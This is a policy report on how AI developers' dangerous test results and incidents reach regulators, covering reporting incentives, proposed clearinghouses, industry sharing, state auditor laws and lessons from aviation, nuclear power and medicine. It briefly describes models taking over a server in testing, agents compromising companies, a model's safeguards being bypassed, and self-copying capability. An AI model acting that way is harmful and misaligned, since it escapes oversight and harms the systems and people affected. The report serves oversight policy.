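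Officials can also ask the company directly, as the Commission did with OpenAI and Anthropic. A direct request covers events that the company did not consider reportable. It also makes concealment riskier, because a company that has stayed silent about a finding must then disclose it, refuse to answer or lie. The question should be as precise as "Has any model taken over a server in a test since June?", since "Have you had any serious incidents?" lets the developer decide what counts as serious. A developer that never ran such a test can truthfully answer no, so officials should also ask for a list of the tests it ran.

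### Published documents and outside evidence

A developer's publications can expose gaps in its confidential reports. Suppose the release document for a model describes a hacking test that the company ran in March, while the model was already in internal use, but the summary it sent the state in April does not mention the model's hacking ability. Officials would have a good reason to ask why. Only officials can make this comparison, because legislators removed assessments of internally used models from SB 53's public disclosure rules, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If the company never releases the model, there may be no public document to compare with the summary.

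Officials could also compare developers. If two companies' models perform similarly on public tests but only one company reports that its model can break into servers, the other may have run weaker tests or withheld the result. The difference would justify questioning the second company, but it would not prove either explanation, because models with similar overall scores can have different skills.

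Victims and outside researchers are better at exposing incidents than at exposing capability findings. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hugging Face disclosed its own break-in and Reuters later reported that the agents had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company. The server takeover in the example had no victim who could complain. Outside researchers might discover the same ability after the model's release, as Amazon's researchers did when they got past Fable 5's safeguards, but they cannot test a model before they have access to it.

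### What developers have promised to tell governments

The Future of Life Institute compared eight AI companies' practices in November 2025, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. It found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Among these five, it found promises to notify a government about dangerous models only from Anthropic and Google, as described earlier. Google's commitment was weaker than Anthropic's because Google said only that it would "aim to share" information about an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. For the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the institute mostly described legal duties to report unlawful content.

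OpenAI told the institute that it had incident response plans and could quickly withdraw a model, but the quoted answer doesn't mention telling a government. Z.ai said it had a 24-hour protocol and named contacts at government agencies. The institute recorded what companies published or said about themselves, and a company may notify officials privately. The comparison also predates the incidents of 2026 and SB 53's reporting duties, which began that January, so it is better evidence of how little companies had committed to than of how they behave now.

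### Fines and the chance of discovery

A developer that cared only about money would file a required report if

p × F > q × C

Here p is the chance that officials discover a withheld report, F is the fine, q is the chance that filing the report leads to a costly restriction, and C is the cost of that restriction. Under SB 53, F is at most $1 million per violation. To estimate C, take a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for a large developer, and suppose that an order like the one against Fable 5 stopped all its sales for 19 days:

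C = $500 million × 19/365 ≈ $26 million

Even if discovery were certain, the fine would exceed the expected cost of reporting only if q were below about 4%. If officials discovered one withheld report in ten, q would have to be below 0.4%. A company with other products would lose a smaller share of its revenue, but many developers earn far more than $500 million. The Fable 5 order is weak evidence of how large q is, because the report came from Amazon.

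Real companies have other reasons to report. If officials discovered that a company had withheld a report, they might impose the same restriction, and the company could lose customers and face lawsuits. Suppose discovery brought the $1 million fine and the same $26 million loss. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence would rise from $100,000 to $2.7 million, and reporting would have the lower expected cost whenever q was below about 10%.

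Doubling the fine and doubling the chance of discovery raise the expected fine equally, but only a higher chance of discovery makes those other losses more likely. No fine would help where the law doesn't require a report, as with the server takeover in California.

Daily fines of up to $1 million, as in the FRONTIER Act, would make long concealment much more expensive. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a similar maximum in an earlier draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan. At $1 million a day, withholding a report for 100 days could cost $100 million, or $10 million on average if officials had a 10% chance of discovering it. Regulators could also strengthen the incentive to report by inspecting more records. In the example of the 400 tests, an inspector who read 80 records instead of 40 would raise the chance of finding a reportable result from about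 34% to 59%.

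## What intermediaries have been proposed or set up for AI reports?

A developer would find it harder to stay silent about a dangerous test result if somebody outside the company also saw it. Proposed intermediaries have one of three jobs. A clearinghouse collects reports from many sources and sends each to the people who can act on it. An industry body passes warnings between competitors. An assessor examines a developer's models and safeguards and judges the danger for itself.

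By early December 2026 several leading companies had agreed to share warnings with one another, and California and Illinois had passed laws on assessors that were not yet operating. Congress had not created a clearinghouse.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, produced the most detailed plan for a clearinghouse. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed that Congress assign a government office, the "coordinator", to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to "defenders" who could respond. They interviewed 66 experts from governments, AI companies, testing organisations and universities, and revised the design in response to criticism.

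The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers report software flaws privately to the companies that can repair them. A dangerous AI capability is harder to deal with because no single company can repair it. If a model can break into servers, its developer can restrict access to the model, but every hospital and power company has to fix its own systems before somebody else builds a similar model. The plan is meant to give them as much time as possible to do so.

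Under the plan, developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, and contracted evaluators, independent researchers and government testers could report them too. The plan defines dangerous capabilities as Biden's executive order did, so a test result would be enough for a report, even without an incident. An outside researcher could tell the developer, which would then have to tell the coordinator. If the developer did nothing, the researcher could go to the coordinator directly.

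The report would list all the tests for dangerous capabilities that the developer had run on the model, with their results. This would help officials see how thoroughly the developer had tested the model. The report would also describe the model's safeguards and the computing power used to train it, but leave out its architecture, training data and training methods, which thieves would want. O'Brien and colleagues call for reporting deadlines but don't specify any. They cite a 72-hour rule for critical infrastructure and a one-hour rule for federal agencies as precedents from cybersecurity.

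The coordinator's staff would confirm what kind of danger a report described and decide how urgent it was. They would not normally repeat the test. In both of the paper's worked examples, the agency that leads the response does that. Developers and known experts could sign their reports electronically to have them flagged as high priority, because reports from the general public would probably be more numerous and less reliable.

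The proposal called for NIST or a similar body to create a scale for ranking reports by adapting the one CISA uses for software flaws. Under CISA's system, staff answer a few questions about a flaw, such as whether attackers could automate its use and how it might affect the public. The answers lead to one of four decisions: "Track", "Track*" (monitor more closely), "Attend" or "Act". The proposal favored this system over the common practice of scoring flaws by severity, on the grounds that a score doesn't specify what an official should do.

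Labels such as "high" would still need numerical definitions, because one official might use the word for a capability expected to cause 10 deaths and another for a capability expected to cause 1,000.

The coordinator would send the report to a standing group for that type of danger, led by one agency and including companies and outside experts. For example, CISA would lead on cyberattacks, and the defence and health departments on biological weapons. No agency is clearly responsible for some dangers, such as a model that can copy itself to new machines, so the coordinator might have to lead the response itself. A severe and urgent threat to hundreds of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council.

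### Where the coordinator would sit

O'Brien and colleagues considered four existing agencies and did not choose between them. The drawbacks in the table are judgements based on the agencies' other work and on events since 2024.

| Agency | The authors' case for it | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Already received test reports under Biden's order, and knows AI hardware from its work on export controls | Developers may not confide in an office that can restrict their products |
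| US AI Safety Institute, Commerce Department (now CAISI) | Expertise in AI safety, and no regulatory powers for companies to fear | Cannot order anyone to act |
| CISA, Homeland Security Department | Experience of sharing cyber threats with agencies and companies | An intruder broke into one of its systems in 2024 |
| Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, Energy Department | Access to the department's testing tools, including classified ones, and links to its nuclear security staff | Has closer ties to nuclear experts than to hospitals or software companies |

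The office would have 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million a year, and would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. The paper predicts that most early reports would come from five to ten companies that tested their models roughly every quarter. If each company filed a separate report every quarter on each of the paper's six risk areas, that would make 120 to 240 reports a year. At 1,000 reports, each staff member would handle about 67 a year, or more than one a week. The staff should be able to manage that if they only sort the reports, but not if they also have to investigate them.

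If the government did not set up a coordinator, a private organisation could do the job. It would have to persuade both companies and officials to trust it, and it could not order anyone to respond.

### How the coordinator would handle the server takeover

One of the paper's worked examples is close to the earlier case in which a model took over a server on a closed test network. Applied to that case, the plan would work as follows:

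1. The developer's testers see the takeover during training, and the company sends the coordinator a report.
2. The coordinator confirms that this is a hacking capability, marks it as urgent and sends it to the cyber group, which CISA leads.
3. CISA checks the test, finds the result alarming and tells the National Security Council. The developer meanwhile improves the security around the model.
4. Agencies responsible for sectors such as energy and water work with the developer, using the model to find flaws in critical systems so that the operators can repair them.

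In the paper's scenario, a rival country builds a similar model a year later, but its attacks have little effect because the United States has already fixed the most serious flaws. This ending is hypothetical and rather hopeful, since operators do not always install fixes quickly, as the WannaCry attack showed.

The plan also depends on secrecy. It can give defenders extra time only if hostile groups don't know about the capability or can't get hold of a model that has it. If the developer had already published the model's weights, a confidential report would help much less.

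O'Brien and colleagues assume that adequate tests exist and will improve, but several of the experts they interviewed doubted that existing tests capture the main risks. The coordinator could also struggle to compare companies' reports, because a test built for one company's model may be hard to run on another's.

The proposal is also meant to let companies report without risking regulatory liability. But the coordinator would pass reports to other agencies, some of which regulate companies. Unless Congress restricted how those agencies could use the reports, as it did for cyber incident reports under CIRCIA, developers would have little reason to believe they were protected.

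### What has happened to the plan since 2024

If Congress did not pass a new reporting law, the plan's fallback was to keep the compulsory reports under Biden's executive order. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, seven months after the plan was published, and no federal law has replaced the reporting requirement.

Parts of the 2024 paper's design have since appeared elsewhere, though it is unclear whether the paper influenced them. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a single federal office to report to, but mainly for incidents. The October 2026 guidance invites companies to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to centres at NIST and the NSA. The process Emil Michael is designing for the White House is supposed to include "early warnings", which might cover test results.

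There was no coordinator in the Fable 5 case, and Amazon's chief executive passed the company's finding to the government in conversations with senior officials. A coordinator would have given Amazon somewhere to send the finding and could have had specialists assess it before the Commerce Department acted. Officials might still have restricted the model, but they would have had a technical assessment to refer to.

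### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. In 2025 it announced that member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about serious risks to national security and public safety. The Future of Life Institute lists its three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as a way of phrasing requests that gets past its safeguards.
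- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society.

The server takeover would fit the third category. If the developer shared the finding, other companies could check within days whether their own models could do the same. They might be faster than a government office because they already have the models, test equipment and staff.

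Before the agreement, companies were reluctant to share test results. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that companies feared leaking valuable secrets and did not know whether sharing with competitors would break antitrust law. Little is publicly known about how well the agreement has overcome this reluctance. The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that the details of how the agreement is used were unclear, so outsiders cannot tell how often companies share information or how much they leave out.

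The agreement also doesn't cover every developer. The institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies. If a company outside the Forum had a model with the same hacking ability, it might not receive the warning.

The institute describes sharing between companies but mentions no duty to inform a government. California's law would not require a company that warned its competitors about the server takeover to tell officials too. Several companies could therefore know about a dangerous capability without state officials knowing.

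However, sharing makes a finding harder to hide, because staff at several companies know about it and officials have more people to ask. A regulator could ask each member for a list of the capabilities of concern it had shared or received since a certain date, then compare the answers. That would require legal power to demand information, which the European Commission has and California's Office of Emergency Services does not.

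### California's voluntary assessors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about outside assessors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state recognise expert assessors, and AB 1405 sets rules for AI auditors more generally. Companies could already hire outside testers, as CIO Dive notes, so the laws mainly help companies and the public judge which testers are qualified and independent.

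SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the methods of assessment. The agency must consider an IVO's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the company it assesses. It must also write suspension procedures that take account of misleading reports, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses.

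The law does not require any developer to use an IVO. A developer that wants an assessment can choose an IVO and pay it at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The law gives the IVO no right to see models or documents, so its access depends on what the developer agrees to.

Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report, starting no sooner than 12 months after the state recognises it. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods and describe relevant changes to its governance and funding. It does not have to include what the IVO found at any company.

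If an IVO watched the model take over the server, it could therefore comply with SB 813 by describing its hacking test in the yearly report without mentioning that a model had passed. The law neither requires nor forbids it to warn the state sooner. Whether it did so would probably depend on its contract with the developer, who could ask for a confidentiality clause.

Earlier versions would have given these bodies a much larger role. The amendment history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the attorney general would have appointed private organisations to certify AI models as safe and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. The organisations would have reported each year on whether existing tests and safeguards were adequate for the risks they had observed. A certificate would also have helped a developer defend itself in a lawsuit over harm caused by the model. Legislators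 removed all of this, and under the final law an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not sell or carry out these audits. Auditors may not have interests that would impair their independence, or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job with that company for a year after the audit.

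The auditor must give its report to the company it audited. The digest mentions no duty to send the findings to the state. But the law prohibits auditing firms from punishing employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing. This may give a worried employee some protection, though it would not necessarily stop the developer from hiring a different firm the following year.

Newsom has ordered state agencies to implement both laws faster. His November recommendations would go further and require developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. That would prevent a developer from declining an assessment. His announcement did not specify whether the testers would have to send their findings to the state, which matters just as much for keeping the regulator informed.

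### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, so developers cannot avoid outside scrutiny there, although they can in California. Developers must still report incidents directly to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, so an auditor cannot delay or filter those reports.

The audits could matter more for capability findings, which the incident rules do not cover. In financial auditing, the audited company usually pays the auditor and gives it access to its records. If AI audits work the same way, the state would learn about the server takeover only if the auditor had to report it or the developer chose to. Otherwise, the state would have to rely on the developer's summaries of risk from internal use.

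A yearly audit schedule is also slow when developers may release several models a year. If an auditor finished in January and the takeover happened in February, the next audit might not cover it for almost a year.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic has proposed outside assessors who would have to warn the government of certain imminent risks. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft that Anthropic shared privately with members of Congress. Developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department themselves. The assessors would register with the department and regularly review developers and their models. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have 72 hours to tell the department.

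The draft builds on a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a California hearing, quotes the framework at length. The developer would engage and presumably pay the evaluator, although the evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted versions of its latest risk report and model documentation. The developer would also have to give reasonable answers to the evaluator's questions.

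The evaluator would publish a review of the company's risk report and say whether it disagreed with the main conclusions. It could not reveal confidential information, such as a model's architecture or matters of national security, but would otherwise be largely free to criticise the company. These terms require much more openness than SB 813 does. If the bill keeps them, an evaluator could alert the public to a problem even when it did not have to make an urgent report to the government.

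The duty to report within 72 hours applies only if the danger is "imminent". An evaluator that saw the server takeover might decide that the danger was not imminent because the model was still confined to the company. Officials might then not learn of the concern until the evaluator published its review. The FRONTIER Act covers this situation better because its assessors would also have to report within seven days if a new capability undermined their earlier favourable assessment.

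Anthropic has an interest in these rules because they would apply to its models. The draft would let the government block a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a severe, near-term risk. If the department's June order against Fable 5 fell under these rules, the department could not repeat it without a judge's approval. Baker Botts says the bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting, possibly including those in California and Illinois.

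### Which of these bodies could hold a report back?

Only the coordinator would stand between the developer and the agencies that respond to its report. It could give a report too low a priority for anyone to act on it. To limit this risk, the proposal would also let companies contact other agencies directly. The other bodies work alongside the developer's own reporting duties, so they could not block a report the developer sent to the state. They could, however, keep quiet about dangers they found or heard about themselves, whereas the EU scientific panel's job includes alerting the AI Office.

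| Body | Could it stop a developer's report from reaching those who can act? | Could it keep its own knowledge from the regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator in the 2024 proposal | Yes, by ranking the report too low, unless the developer also contacted another agency | A government coordinator could fail to pass on what it knew; a private one could leave the government uninformed |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Yes, as far as the published description shows |
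| IVO under California's SB 813 | No | Yes, because its yearly report need not include findings |
| Registered auditor under California's AB 1405 | No | Probably, because its report goes to the company |
| Auditor under Illinois's SB 315 | No, because incident reports go directly to the state | Yes, unless it has to send its findings to the state |
| Evaluator under Anthropic's draft bill | No, because developers would report incidents to the Commerce Department themselves | Not if it judged a listed risk to be imminent; otherwise it could wait for its published review |

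## How have intermediaries worked in aviation, nuclear power and medicine?

Most AI intermediaries are still only planned, but other American industries have used intermediaries for decades. NASA collects pilots' accounts of their own mistakes, nuclear companies pay for a body that inspects and rates their plants, and hospitals send analyses of medical errors to private organisations. In each case the regulator sees only part of the information the intermediary has.

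### Aviation: reports that go to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

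The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975. But pilots had good reason not to confess mistakes to an agency that can fine them and suspend their certificates. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's admission that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community" from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

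NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. Two analysts read it within five working days, decide how urgent it is and match it with other reports of the same event. The analysts include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and can phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip with the reporter's name, removes other identifying details and destroys the original. According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

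Some reports do reach the authorities with names attached:

| What the report describes | Who receives it | Does NASA remove the names first? |
|---|---|---|
| A crime | Justice Department and FAA | No |
| An accident | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, and FAA | No |
| An urgent hazard | FAA and others who can fix it | Yes |
| Anything else | NASA's analysts, who put selected reports in a public database | Yes |

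Except for crimes and accidents, the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. A pilot who files a report also gets some protection if the FAA learns of the violation another way, for instance from a controller. The FAA can still record the violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
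- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Because of the words "should have known", a pilot does not get more time to report a mistake by failing to notice it. None of the AI reporting laws has an equivalent.

A report to NASA does not replace any report the law requires. An aircraft's operator must still notify the NTSB immediately of an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. Investigators therefore learn about crashes directly, while NASA mainly adds information about mistakes that might otherwise have stayed secret.

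ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million in total. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot fix hazards itself, so it sends each alert to someone who can. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA set a date for correcting a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction.

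The lives the system has saved are much harder to count. NASA says ASRS contributed considerably to a 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit at critical moments, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports doesn't measure safety either. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, probably because the pandemic grounded so many flights.

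Anonymity also limits what the FAA can learn. It can find out that a taxiway confuses pilots, but not whether one pilot or one airline keeps making the same mistake. Once NASA has destroyed the original report, nobody can ask the person who filed it for more details.

### Nuclear power: inspection by the industry itself

The nuclear industry also failed to pass on a warning. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators misread the symptoms, but the reactor's manufacturer did not effectively warn its other customers. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", as quoted in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991),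 a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

The companies responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund and govern. According to a 2007 description in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents from member companies.

INPO collects accounts of events at nuclear plants and warns other plants about problems that could recur. According to an NRC letter, American plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, too many for one company to screen cheaply.

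INPO also sends teams to inspect plants. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, described a two-week visit to Nine Mile Point in New York, where 20 evaluators followed staff as they worked. They identified five strengths and two areas for improvement. INPO graded plants from 1, the best, to 4, and had rated this one 2. The plant's owner must answer each criticism in writing, and the next team checks what it has done. The reports and ratings are confidential, so the public seldom learns these details.

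INPO cannot fine a plant or shut it down. It relies on peer pressure between companies, and it gives its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the companies sponsor. An insurer that knows a plant's weaknesses can account for them when it sets the premium.

#### What the regulator sees

The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) governs what INPO shares with the commission. NRC staff may read INPO's evaluations at the plant or at INPO's offices in Atlanta, and they expect to observe several evaluations a year. INPO also tells the NRC which events it considers significant and sends it copies of the warnings it issues to the industry, which the NRC agrees not to publish. The NRC will pursue correction of problems INPO finds only if they are significant to safety and it has no other reasonable way to do its job. The agreement is not legally binding, so the NRC can depart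 from it when safety requires.

Plants must report shutdowns and other listed events directly to the NRC, which publishes the reports. INPO therefore cannot keep the NRC from learning of a serious event.

Some routine data does pass through INPO, which sends the NRC each plant's operating hours and shutdowns every quarter, normally within 45 days. The NRC has agreed not to hold a plant responsible if a fault in INPO's network makes the data late or wrong. An AI law that let developers report through an intermediary would also have to specify who is responsible for a late report.

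#### Has it worked, and for whom?

In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. In 1982, however, the NRC had cut back on one type of inspection because INPO was doing similar work. For these inspections, teams of six to ten experienced NRC inspectors reviewed how plants were managed. They visited ten plants in 1981 but about three to six a year after the cut. One purpose of the visits was to judge how effective INPO was, so the NRC reduced its checks on INPO when it was starting to rely on it more.

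INPO's secrecy also reduced what the public knew. The NRC sometimes dropped its own public notice when INPO had already warned the industry about a problem. It did this about 12 times in two years, while issuing about 90 notices a year. One of the dropped notices concerned relief valves that three plants had set incorrectly. INPO's warning about the valves was available to every plant but not to people who lived nearby. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had done. The 2007 agreement goes only part of the way, because it lets the NRC treat INPO's warning as one factor in dropping a notice, though not as the sole reason.

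INPO's officials told GAO that publication would make staff less candid and encourage companies to aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. A federal court ruled in 1990 that the NRC could withhold INPO's event reports, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1992. INPO's argument is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it because they cannot compare the secret reports with what later happened at the plants. Residents also cannot check that a company has fixed what INPO found.

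The evidence that INPO improves safety is encouraging but indirect. NRC staff who had run the management inspections told GAO that INPO's evaluations were more comprehensive than their own. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* finds clear evidence that plants have performed better since 2000, but does not separate INPO's contribution from those of NRC inspectors and the plants themselves. INPO can also miss serious problems. In 2002, after years of visits by both INPO and the NRC, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

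In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that reduce its baseline inspection hours by 38%. It cited better performance, new technology and instructions from Congress and the president, rather than INPO's work. But if INPO keeps up its visits, its confidential evaluations will make up a larger share of plants' outside scrutiny. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) adds that the NRC will document fewer minor problems, which leaves less for the public to read.

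### Medicine: legal privilege for hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created patient safety organizations (PSOs), which help hospitals and other providers learn from errors. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), explains that providers choose whether to work with a PSO. The government listed 108 PSOs in 2023 but does not fund their work. Regulators, health insurers and accreditation bodies cannot become PSOs.

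Under the act, analysis that a hospital prepares for a PSO and sends to it is privileged, so with limited exceptions nobody can obtain it by subpoena or in a lawsuit. The privilege does not cover original records such as a patient's medical file. Suppose a nurse misreads a label and gives a patient ten times the correct dose. The patient's lawyer can still obtain the chart that records the dose, but the hospital's analysis of why the error happened can be privileged.

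#### Can a hospital shield what the state requires?

Many states require hospitals to record or report serious errors. A hospital might send a patient safety organization (PSO) a document that state law requires, then claim that the document is privileged. Courts have disagreed about whether such documents are privileged.

Illinois's licensing department subpoenaed the pharmacy chain Walgreens for its reports of medication errors by three pharmacists. In 2012 a state appeals court held that the reports were privileged because Walgreens had prepared them for its patient safety organization (PSO). The department could still look for other evidence, such as prescription records.

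Kentucky's supreme court took a narrower view of the privilege. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), it decided that the act did not protect information that a state-required incident report would normally contain. It refined this in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), holding that a hospital that has met its state reporting duties can keep its separate analysis confidential. The federal health department said in guidance that year that material created to meet an outside legal duty is not privileged. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's supreme court held that the state constitution still gave patients the right to obtain records of adverse incidents.

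#### What the evaluations found

The inspector general's 2025 review concludes that the programme "has fallen short" on a national scale. But according to HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a majority of acute care hospitals were working with a PSO, and almost all of them considered it useful.

The main failure is in combining the PSOs' data. Congress wanted a national database that could reveal patterns across hospitals, but PSOs do not have to contribute, and only 3 to 13 of them did each year between 2010 and 2022. Hospitals define harm differently, and in 2023 only 23 of the 44 PSOs that reported working with hospitals collected data in the format the database accepts. Uncertainty about the legal protections also makes some hospitals reluctant to share data.

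The review's account of the causes relies on interviews with five PSOs, four hospitals and a few experts, so it explains the problems better than it measures how common they are. According to HHS OIG, by March 2026 the responsible agency had clarified the database's cybersecurity protections and the limits on how others may use the data, but had not finished aligning the programme with other safety efforts.

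Hospitals do not seem to have become much safer overall. The inspector general found that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008 and 25% in 2018. Patient safety organisations (PSOs) may still have helped, since the rate might have risen without them.

A PSO also cannot analyse an error that the hospital never noticed. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that hospitals' systems had missed 49% of harm events, down from 86% in a 2012 report. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* adds that hospitals had to tell federal or state authorities about few of the events they captured, and failed to report some of those.

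### What is different about AI

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, argues that AI law should copy nuclear and aviation law because the worst AI accidents could be comparable to those in the other two industries. He cites a 1975 estimate that a reactor accident could kill 3,000 people within a short time, and the 1977 collision of two airliners in Tenerife, which killed 583. This is a good argument for a reporting scheme, but it does not show that the same kind of scheme would work for AI. That depends more on who reports, what they report, and how often.

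Removing a company's name from a report might not hide who sent it, because there are so few frontier AI developers. NASA can protect an airline pilot's identity the same way because there are thousands of pilots.

INPO's approach does not need anonymity, because the members know which plant it is inspecting. But AI developers compete much more directly than electricity companies, many of which had their own service areas. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill saw a similar obstacle when it considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, where companies guard their technology from rivals. A small membership also makes impartial oversight harder. If five AI companies each had one seat on the board, every inspection would examine one director's company, which would be a direct competitor of the other four directors' companies.

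**There are few events.** Analysts at NASA learn from repetition. Suppose one report in 1,000 reveals a particular cause. The 106,087 reports that NASA received in 2023 would contain about 106 examples. If AI developers filed 240 reports a year, roughly the rate implied by TechRadar's higher estimate of this year's incidents, the chance of seeing no example at all would be:

P(none) = (1 − 0.001)^240 ≈ 79%

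An AI intermediary would therefore have to learn by studying individual cases closely. It would also have far fewer reports to sort. NASA received 408 reports per working day in 2023, while 240 a year is about one per working day, not counting near misses and test results.

**Findings about AI capabilities can help attackers.** NASA can publish thousands of aviation safety reports because a description of a confusing runway sign is of little use to an attacker, but the prompts that made a model break into a server would be far more useful. AI developers could share such details within a closed group, as nuclear companies do through INPO, but an attacker could then steal them from the member with the weakest security.

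**Investigators often cannot establish the cause of an AI incident.** A pilot can explain on the phone that two signs looked alike, but when an AI model explains what it did, nobody can be sure that the explanation is the real one. Ortega notes that current tools cannot reliably explain why a system produced a particular output, and Wei and Heim describe the investigation and analysis of AI incidents as immature. Ortega's proposal partly avoids the problem. Before release, a developer would set out why its model did not threaten national security, and it would later have to report any event that weakened one of those claims within 24 hours of discovering the event. If a model broke into a server after its developer had said it couldn't, an official could see that the claim was wrong without knowing why the model had done it.

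Aviation's immunity rule also fits AI companies badly. It protects people who make inadvertent mistakes, but finding that a model has a dangerous capability usually doesn't involve a mistake, and a company that releases a model despite an alarming test result does so deliberately. The rule would suit individual employees better, such as an engineer who forgot to disconnect a test machine from the internet.

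### Which lessons still apply

All three industries kept a direct route to the authorities for at least some serious events. The legal disputes in medicine arose when hospitals and pharmacies claimed that a privilege meant for learning also covered records the state wanted. Kentucky's approach would transfer well to AI. A developer would first give the state everything the law requires, and only its additional analysis for the intermediary would be privileged. Limits on how the government may use the required report would be a separate question.

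Medicine also shows the value of a check that does not depend on anyone's reports. The inspector general's own reviewers examined patients' medical records and found that hospitals had missed about half of the harm. Random inspections of developers' test records could provide a similar check for AI, even with few companies and few incidents, because each company runs many tests.

Nuclear power's experience suggests that outside assessors should examine the technology as well as the company's procedures. In 1984 an NRC team reviewed the management of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The following year, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the plant's cooling water system. The NRC later replaced these management reviews with inspections that also covered the equipment. An AI assessor who reads a developer's safety framework but never tests the model could make the same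 mistake.

Having several sources of information also helps. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. For AI, customers, cloud companies and the victims of break-ins could fill some of the gaps in developers' reports.

Finally, a regulator can reward honesty without an intermediary. Early in 2026 the NRC decided that problems of low to moderate significance will no longer count towards stricter oversight if the plant finds them itself. Inspectors still check that the plant has fixed them. An AI regulator could treat developers the same way and would still know who had reported what.

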